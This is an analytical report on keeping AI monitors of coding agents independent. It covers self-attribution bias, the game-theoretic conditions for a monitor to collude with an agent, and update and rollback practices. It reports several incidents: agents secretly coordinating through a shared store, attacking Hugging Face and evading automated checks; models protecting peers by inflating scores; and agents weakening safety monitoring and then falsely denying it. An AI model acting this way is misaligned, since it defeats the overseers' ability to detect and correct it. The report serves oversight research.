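Developers often test monitors on fixed examples that people or other models wrote. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias even if it uses the same conversation format as the deployed monitor. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that had produced the bias, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had generated itself, and in the coding tests it often vanished when the developer inserted another model's work as if it were the model's own.

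Suppose a company wants its coding agent to review its own changes and tests this on 1,000 stored patches from other models. The agent separates good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, so the company uses these results to set a threshold for flagging bad patches. In deployment, the agent reviews patches it has just written, and the same threshold misses many more of the bad ones. Testing on more stored patches would make the company more confident in an accuracy estimate that is wrong for deployment. The test needs to use patches the agent has just written, in the same conversation format as in deployment.

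Moving the review to a new conversation is a simple remedy. The model then receives the patch as material from a user, with no earlier reply to defend. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the conversation. It also doesn't fix the model's blind spots.

Khullar and colleagues ran short, simple experiments and didn't test long agent sessions. The effect varied between tasks. In one set of computer tasks, ratings shifted even though the model hadn't generated the actions, so a test on stored actions may sometimes reveal the bias. If such a test finds no bias, that is only weak evidence that an agent reviewing its own work is reliable.

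### What a copy understands better than an outsider

A monitor that closely resembles the agent has the clear advantage that it can better predict what the agent will do. A monitor can read the agent's written reasoning to judge whether the coming action will break a rule. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into working out which action the reasoning leads to and then judging whether that action breaks the rule.

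Let x be the task, z the agent's reasoning, o its action and y the correct label. The agent's policy, π(o | x, z), gives the probability of each action after that reasoning, and q(o | x, z) is the monitor's estimate of it. The correct labelling rule is g(y | x, o), and the monitor's version of it is v(y | x, o). Anwar and colleagues prove that

monitor's error ≤ average KL(π ‖ q) + average KL(g ‖ v).

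KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first average, the information gap, comes from misreading what the reasoning implies. The second, the elicitation gap, comes from labelling the action wrongly. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice its error.

If the monitor uses the agent's own policy to predict the action, then q equals π and the information gap is zero, but the elicitation gap can still be large. Suppose the coding agent skips a required security test 90 percent of the time after writing that it will handle the tests "the usual way". A copy of the agent predicts this rate exactly but estimates only a 20 percent chance that skipping the test breaks the rules. A monitor from another developer predicts a 60 percent chance that the agent skips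 the test and a 95 percent chance that skipping it breaks the rules. Both correctly treat a completed test as harmless.

| Monitor | Information gap | Elicitation gap | Estimated chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 0 | 1.45 | 18% |
| Other developer's model | 0.23 | 0.05 | 57% |

The true chance is 90 percent. If each monitor raises an alert when its estimate is above 50 percent, only the outsider raises one, although it understands the agent less well.

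The theorem takes the monitor's labels, v, as given, so it doesn't cover whether a monitor will report what it has understood. The elicitation gap measures how wrong the labels are, but not why. The monitor may misunderstand the rule, a misleading argument in the reasoning may distract it, or it may tend to approve whatever a copy of itself does. All three produce the same term in the formula.

Using a copy also doesn't guarantee a zero information gap. The gap is zero only if the monitor uses the agent's policy to predict its actions, for example by continuing the agent's reasoning several times and seeing which actions follow. A copy that is asked only for a verdict may not do this.

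Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation gap to cause most errors with current models, because these models have little ability to write reasoning that only they can interpret. If that changes, familiarity will matter more. They cite a 2025 study by Stickland and Korbak in which a model trained to write such reasoning monitored itself better than other monitors did.

An outside monitor can also become more familiar with the agent by training on records of the agent's reasoning and the actions that followed. This is a good argument for adaptive monitoring. It is also a relatively safe way to do it, because the monitor learns what the agent does rather than what is acceptable. Engineers would have to keep the part of the monitor that predicts actions separate from the part that judges them, so that training the first doesn't alter the second.

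### What deliberate collusion would require

Because a monitor might withhold a report, some researchers worry about collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion in the usual way, as several actors coordinating to break the rules and gain an advantage at others' expense. The agents in the game by Luo and colleagues learned to approve unchecked work without needing to coordinate, because the feedback rewarded leniency. Deliberate collusion between a monitor and the model it watches has stricter requirements.

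The two systems would need a shared aim that an honest report would frustrate, such as keeping the current model in service. The monitor would have to recognise that the action came from an ally. They would also need a channel through which to agree on what to let pass, or enough similarity to reach the same decision separately. Finally, each would have to expect to gain from cooperating, despite the risk that the other reports the scheme. If success is worth G, exposure costs L and the partner cooperates with probability c, collusion pays only if

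cG > (1 − c)L, which means c > L/(G + L).

If getting caught is nine times as bad as succeeding is good, each system must be more than 90 percent sure that the other will collude. Unrelated systems would find that hard, but a copy could use its own inclination as a guide to its partner's, which is one reason to expect copies to collude. Copies would also probably share any aims they have, and because they respond alike to similar inputs, they might be able to collude without communicating. Some researchers go further and argue that any group of very capable systems that would all benefit from cooperating will probably find a way to do it, including ways that their designers didn't foresee.

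Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about using advanced AI safely, replies in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers control most of the conditions that make collusion easier. AI systems can collude more easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely and interact repeatedly. Drexler proposes using many different systems with separate tasks and limited communication, in which some suggest plans and others look for faults. A single critic can then thwart collusion by reporting a problem. For example, if five monitors each have an independent 30 percent chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent, but it stays at 30 percent if the five are copies that always decide alike.

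Drexler's argument is convincing for the arrangement he describes, but many companies monitor their agents differently. They pair one agent with one monitor from the same model family, so the systems are few and similar. The monitor also reads what the agent writes, so the agent can communicate with it. Adaptive monitoring adds another difficulty because the monitor carries lessons from earlier sessions into later ones, whereas Drexler recommends keeping models fixed from one problem to the next so that each decision has no history.

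Some evidence suggests that models will protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among these behaviours, which is the form most relevant to a monitor. The researchers tentatively suggest that the cause may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like solidarity (Fortune, 2026). A model that protects another would be a poor monitor, even without the agreement between models that collusion requires.

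### The agents that found each other in July 2026

The clearest case of unplanned coordination comes from an OpenAI test described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

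Most of the conditions for collusion were present. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one internal model. They recognised each other as agents in a similar position and could communicate through the software store. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how the benchmark scored them and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some tried to evade automated checks.

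None of this proves that a monitor would collude with an agent, because the agents were all doing tasks and OpenAI had not assigned any of them to watch the others. Many agents that saw misconduct wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, but a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. A monitor is assigned to watch and has a way to report, so these reasons wouldn't apply to it in the same way.

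The investigation provides more direct evidence about monitors. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about 5 percent of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. They found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

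The reviewer was lenient even though it was reading a transcript rather than rating an action it had just taken, so moving a review out of the original conversation may not be enough to prevent leniency. However, nobody compared GPT-5.6 Sol with an unrelated reviewer, and better prompts improved the results somewhat. The leniency may instead come from how language models summarise long transcripts, whoever produced them.

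Khullar and colleagues call the leniency they measured "collusion-like" but think it unlikely that the models were scheming. A monitor may therefore be lenient without colluding, so a company can't show that its monitor is strict just by ruling out collusion.

### When each agent leaves the check to another

The agents that thought reporting was somebody else's task show a simpler problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to act on a danger when others could also act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents behave the same way. They gave a task either to one agent or to a team of nine instances of the same model, made up of one manager and eight coders who each built a part.

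One task was to write a program that selects which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how to balance them.

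Teams of Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

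To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The table shows how many percentage points more of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, before and after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

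| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the benefit came from more testing and repair. The safety document, in which the manager set out the safety requirements, seems instead to have made the coders more cautious. A lead and a document together gave the most reliable results on both programming tasks.

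Peer review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A company that adds more AI reviewers may therefore not improve its monitoring. If each reviewer checks one part and assumes that another will test the whole, a harmful result can pass every review even if the reviewers aren't colluding.

The evidence for this explanation is good on the sepsis task but weaker on the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had each program's results when it labelled the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models, and the scores measured how they balanced two conflicting goals rather than how well they caught another agent's misconduct. Still, the evidence that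 naming a safety lead helped comes from comparing teams directly, so it doesn't depend on those labels. A company with several AI monitors could run the same comparison by making one of them responsible for the whole system and measuring whether the group catches more planted faults.

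## How to keep a monitor independent of what it monitors

Suppose the company with the coding agent updates its monitor every Monday. Each time, the company has to decide which of the previous week's sessions the monitor may learn from, who labels them, which base model to train, how to test the new version and who may change the monitor. The agent can influence each of these decisions, so each needs its own protection.

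### Choosing the data, the labels and the base model

All 10,000 of last week's sessions came from the agent, so a week of bad behavior could shift the monitor's baseline for normal behavior. To prevent this, the company can limit the weight of recent sessions and regularly reset the baseline to a checked one, though the monitor will then raise more false alarms after harmless changes. The evidence for resets and fixed references comes mostly from industrial detectors and image classifiers.

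People then label the flagged sessions and a random sample of the unflagged ones, which counters the selective-labels problem. Random audits come from fields such as fraud detection, and it can take more than a thousand to find a single miss. To discourage blind approval, the company can judge reviewers by whether they examined the required evidence. Luo and colleagues tested this method on AI agents in one kind of game.

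An agent's own account of its work can bias reviewers. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding agent usually submits its changes with an explanation. Reviewers read the explanation before or alongside the code, so they tend to confirm what the agent says it intended, even if they are careful and have plenty of time. A company could hide the explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. That would slow reviews down, and nobody appears to have measured how much it would help people who review AI agents.

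Building the monitor on a base model unrelated to the agent's reduces the risk that it inherits the agent's traits and may reduce the blind spots they share, provided the base model is accurate enough. Starting each update from the base model instead of the previous monitor, as SESG does, also keeps a bad update from carrying over into the next version's weights.

### Comparing each version with a frozen one

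Once the new version is ready, the company can run it and the old one on the same sessions. Suppose the old version catches 170 of 200 harmful sessions and the new one catches 174. Let c be the number that only the new version catches, b the number that only the old one catches, and n the total. Then

change in recall = (c − b)/n.

If c is 14 and b is 10, recall rises by 2 percentage points. The standard error is about √(b + c)/n, or 2.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The company can learn more from the ten lost sessions. If eight of them are skipped security tests, the monitor has probably begun to accept skipped tests. Apollo Research's second round of attacks on Anthropic's coding monitor revealed losses of this kind, although the new version was better overall.

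Comparing each new version of a monitor only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. SESG, for example, allows a new version to lose up to 5 points on an earlier threat. If a company used that rule and measured the loss only against the previous version, the monitor could lose 20 points over four updates and still pass every check. NASA's reviews of O-ring damage had the same weakness. To catch such a decline, the company can keep one early version unchanged and compare every new version with that one too.

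Running both the old and new versions of the monitor on all traffic roughly doubles the computation, though a sample of the traffic may be enough. The extra reading for reviewers is modest. If each version flags 130 sessions a week and 100 of these are the same, a reviewer has 30 more sessions to read, the ones that only the old version flagged.

A flag from the old version is a reason to check a session, not proof that something went wrong. The old version still has its original blind spots, so the comparison can reveal only problems that the monitor used to catch and now misses. It also goes out of date. After a change of model, it could flag most harmless sessions, as Dubey's monitor did, and send thousands of them to the reviewer. The company would then need a new reference version, trained on sessions that people have checked. If it used the current monitor as the new reference instead,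 the reference would accept any deviance that the monitor had already learned to accept.

### Past incidents and planted faults

Testing the monitor on a permanent set of past incidents can reveal the same kind of loss without live traffic. Every confirmed incident goes into the set, and nobody may remove it or train the monitor on it. This requires little more than storage and some discipline.

The set needs many incidents of each kind. If a new version catches all of 60 incidents, its miss rate on similar ones is probably at most 5 percent, by the formula for random audits. But if only five of the 60 are skipped tests, the version could catch all five even with a recall of just 55 percent on that kind of incident. The company would need 59 skipped tests, all of them caught, to support a claim of 95 percent recall.

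A test set of past incidents becomes less useful over time. If engineers train ten candidate monitors each week and release the one with the highest score, they gradually fit the monitor to the set without training on it. They can slow this down by sealing half of the incidents and using that half only a few times a year, though the sealed half will still contain only old incidents.

Planted faults provide new cases. A tester carries out a known bad action in a realistic session, with fake passwords and disposable files so that nothing breaks, and checks whether the monitor flags it. Airports have long tested their staff this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Software engineers have used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers plant P faults, the monitor catches p of them, and it also catches r real cases, then

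estimated number of real cases = r × P/p.

Suppose testers plant 50 faults in a week and the monitor catches 30 of them, along with 30 real deviant sessions. At that 60% catch rate, the estimated total is 50 real deviant sessions, of which the monitor missed 20. Because the test used only 50 planted faults, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 65.

The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier and the monitor catches 45 of the 50, the company will estimate that there were only 33 deviant sessions, of which the monitor missed three. Faults written by the agent's own model may be too easy to spot, since the model may leave out whatever it doesn't recognise as harmful. The company should also keep planted sessions out of the training data, because the monitor could learn their style instead of the harm, as Karne's retrained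 guardrail did.

Developers have already used planted faults on AI monitors. METR (2026) describes an exercise in which an outside tester looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents. The exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed, and produced recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks, which METR expects to be useful for improving the monitoring. A company can test each new version of its monitor on recordings like these, but it also needs new attacks, because engineers will adjust the monitor to the old ones.

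### Records that make an update reversible

If a bad version gets through these tests, the company must be able to find out what changed and undo it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a related problem in an AI tool that helps engineers look for hazards. Its developers applied the tool's own method to the tool itself. The hazards they found included a call to the language model that nobody logged, two documents that came from different model versions without anyone noticing, and governing rules that changed between runs.

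To investigate a monitor's mistakes, the company needs to record each version's weights, prompt, threshold and base model, the sessions in its training data, who or what labelled them, and who approved the release. The monitor should also attach its version number to every score. Software teams routinely keep such records, which mainly require storage and the effort of keeping them complete.

Restoring an earlier version of the monitor may not remove an error it has learned. Suppose version 12 wrongly learns that skipped tests are harmless, and the company uses its verdicts to help choose the training data for versions 13 to 17. If engineers discover the problem six weeks later and go back to version 16, they restore a monitor that learned from the same mistake. They need to return to version 11, discard the labels and examples that version 12 and its successors selected, and rescore about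 60,000 sessions from those six weeks.

Recovery is harder to prove than an attack, as Chen and colleagues explain in a survey of 683 papers on agents that modify themselves. One successful attempt proves that an attack works, but a repair has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. They found little research on repairing later states that resulted from a bad update. Rollback for adaptive monitors is a sensible practice borrowed from software engineering, but there is therefore little direct evidence about how completely it works.

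### Who may change the monitor

The agent should not be able to switch off the monitor or edit its code, prompt, threshold, training data or logs. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

The company can restrict the agent's access to the monitor with methods security engineers have long used. It can run the monitor under a different account, store the monitor's files where the agent has no write permission, and send logs to a store that accepts new entries but no edits. The agent shouldn't be able to read the monitor's scores either, because it could use them to learn what the monitor misses. These restrictions are less convenient, since a coding agent without access to the monitor can't help maintain it.

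Even if permissions keep the agent out of the monitor's files, the agent can still change the monitor indirectly, because it writes the sessions that the monitor learns from. It is therefore still necessary to limit the training data and to compare the monitor with a frozen version.

The team that runs the agent has a reason to want fewer alarms, so it shouldn't be able to raise the alarm threshold alone. A company could let any responsible engineer make the monitor stricter immediately but require approval from someone outside the team to make it more lenient. Carlucci and colleagues found the reverse in the public safety frameworks they studied, which name someone who may temporarily expand the use of a model before an audit but nobody who may restrict it.

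### EVOLVE and the audit of new safety tools

An update can also introduce new faults. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a guardrail for AI agents. As EVOLVE encounters new risks, it writes small safety programs, called guardrail tools, and audits each one before keeping it. Each tool reads the user's request and the agent's planned action and returns "True" if it detects a risk. For example, one tool looks for commands that would copy files to a public folder or other insecure location.

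EVOLVE uses a language model in several roles. It first identifies a risk and writes a tool for it, then searches a library for a similar tool and merges the two. After a trial run in an isolated environment, the model acts as an auditor and checks the tool for ten kinds of security weakness, such as storing private data in a log. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs it and checks it again, up to three times, and a tool that still fails does not enter the library.

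Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three sets of agent sessions with four underlying models. For each set, the table compares EVOLVE's average F1 score across the four models, out of 100, with that of the best of four rival guardrails.

| Test set | EVOLVE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RJudge | 90.7 | 83.2 |
| ASSEBench | 87.9 | 81.9 |
| AgentHarm | 89.6 | 63.5 |

The audit was necessary because, on average, more than 20 percent of new tools had a security weakness, even though the instructions had warned against all ten kinds. Among the tools DeepSeek wrote for programming tasks, the audit reduced the share with a weakness from 45 to 8 percent.

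Four security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE also inspected samples of 360 tools before repair and 360 after, without seeing the auditor's verdicts. They found weaknesses in 86 tools before repair and 26 after. The auditor had missed 12 of the 86 and 6 of the 26, so its miss rate rose from 14 to 23 percent. These numbers are small, but a rise is to be expected when the auditor also guides the repairs, because the faults it can't detect are the most likely to survive.

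The audit that Yang and colleagues call independent is separate only in role. The same underlying model writes the tools, audits them, repairs them and gives the final verdict on the agent's action, so it may have the same blind spots at every stage. The prompt for the final verdict also includes an instruction to be "cautious about rejecting requests" because they have already passed the security tools. This makes the last check depend on the earlier ones, as in NASA's four-level review.

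The audit also checks for flaws in the code, but it doesn't check whether a merged tool has stopped flagging something that an earlier version flagged. Comparing the tool with a frozen version would reveal this. The researchers didn't measure how well EVOLVE detects harm without the audit, but they did test it without two other steps. Removing the step that discovers new kinds of risk lowered the F1 score on RJudge from 91 to 64, and removing the step that merges tools lowered it to 89.

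In another test, GPT-4o used the tool library that EVOLVE had built, frozen after one run. With the tools, GPT-4o judged 78 percent of 252 sessions correctly, up from 63 percent without them, but needed about three model calls per session instead of one. EVOLVE had built the library from the same sessions, so the result is weak evidence of how a frozen library would handle new ones.

### How safeguards weaken inside a laboratory

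A laboratory can test every update and still weaken its monitoring through ordinary decisions about staffing, exceptions and rules. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such problems in an imaginary AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They based the developer on public documents and analyzed it with three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A search of published safety frameworks using the first method, STECA, found four responsibilities with no named owner, including the authority to pause a model. The frameworks also describe four technical controls, such as restricted environments and lists of permitted commands, without naming who writes the rules these controls enforce. A laboratory may have assigned these jobs privately, but an outsider can't check whether anyone is keeping the rules up to date.

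They used the second method, STPA, to look for ways a safety action could fail even if every part works. One such failure is an order to stop an agent that comes too late. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI monitors about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later. By then, a colleague may already have accepted the agent's code.

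The third method, FRAM, is for finding how normal variations in everyday work can add up to a serious problem. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify four patterns. In one, the agent's explanations influence reviewers. In another, a laboratory replaces the agent's model overnight and leaves the monitor calibrated to the old one.

As the agent writes more of the laboratory's code, tests and documentation, reviewers rely more on its work to judge what is normal, and the agent reads more of its own work before its next task. If the agent regularly overlooks a kind of error, the tests that should catch that error may come to miss it too. Restoring an old monitor wouldn't repair those tests, so the laboratory also needs some tests that the agent didn't write.

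In the remaining pattern, several safeguards weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions, keep review requirements the same while the amount of code grows, and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision can seem reasonable, but all of them reduce safety. For example, a rule that detects something that happens about once a year has a 78 percent chance of catching nothing in a given quarter. If two independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of bad changes, 1 percent get past both, but if the same pressure raises both miss rates to 20 percent, 4 percent get through.

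Carlucci and colleagues' analysis identifies things to look for, but they don't claim that any of them is happening at a particular laboratory. They worked from descriptions of how laboratories are supposed to operate and didn't observe anyone at work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which may be false if an agent has learned to evade its monitor.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend checking for such drift by tracking the share of activity that a laboratory monitors, the time from an alert to a response, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor, because these figures could help an attacker.

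### Evaluators who depend on the laboratory

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such outsiders need the same access as employees. Many evaluators used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That is too late to detect misbehaviour during training or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Evaluators also can't learn from the final model whether a company's monitors cover everything or how its staff respond to alerts.

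But evaluators who rely on a laboratory for access may adapt to it, much as a monitor adapts to the system it watches. They might avoid conclusions that could lead the laboratory to withdraw access, or come to see its practices as normal. The terms of access affect how easily this happens.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, would get employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms.

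| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Teams from four organisations, including six people from Apollo Research |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to what each agreed assessment needs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

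Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its team four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Short visits give evaluators less time to adapt to a laboratory, but also less time to notice gradual changes in its practices.

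Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

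The rule on conversations could hide the evidence that matters most for normalization of deviance, such as the private worries some Thiokol engineers had. An evaluator who learned of similar worries at OpenAI might be able to report only that the company had declined to confirm something. The right to disclose a refusal helps because readers at least learn that something is missing.

Money can also compromise independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's programme includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are intended mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

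In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. This last point is a serious objection to Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to bank examiners, because bank examiners get their powers from the law.

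METR's reports so far don't suggest that it avoids criticizing the companies it reviews. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

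The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic, because METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

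These reviews show that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but they come too early to show how years of close contact will affect it. Readers also have to trust METR's account of the evidence they can't see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this trust is a weak basis for safety standards because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Other experts need to see the evidence to develop one. Cotra works for METR but was expressing a personal view.

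### What happened to bank examiners

Bank supervision offers some evidence about evaluators who work closely with the organisations they assess. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim led a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stationed examiners inside large banks. Beim found that the New York Fed's staff were often too deferential to the banks, and one of them reported seeing this "capture" begin within three weeks. The review relied on interviews, so it did not measure how common the problem was.

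*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides stronger evidence. Under United States rules, federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals, so the researchers could compare both supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. More lenient state supervision was associated with more bank failures.

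The cause of the leniency matters for AI evaluators. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that the supervisors were lenient in hope of jobs at banks. Cool-off periods address only that motive, so they might not have helped here.

The study compares two agencies and shows that having them take turns can reveal leniency that would go unnoticed with a single supervisor. It doesn't test whether rotating individual examiners prevents capture. A laboratory could have METR and Apollo Research assess the same monitor in alternate periods, or give both the same records and compare their conclusions. Either option would cost more, and each new team would need time to learn how the laboratory works.

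*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in India that tested a different remedy. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A pollution measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI monitor.

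### Legal duties and deadlines

Under Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system that continues to learn after its release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The developer must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. A monitor that trains on its own verdicts creates such a loop.

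The duty applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safe operation of critical infrastructure. It probably would not cover most monitors of coding agents, but it could cover a monitor that serves as a safety component of a power grid. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

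The main US commitment is voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, on 31 January 2027.
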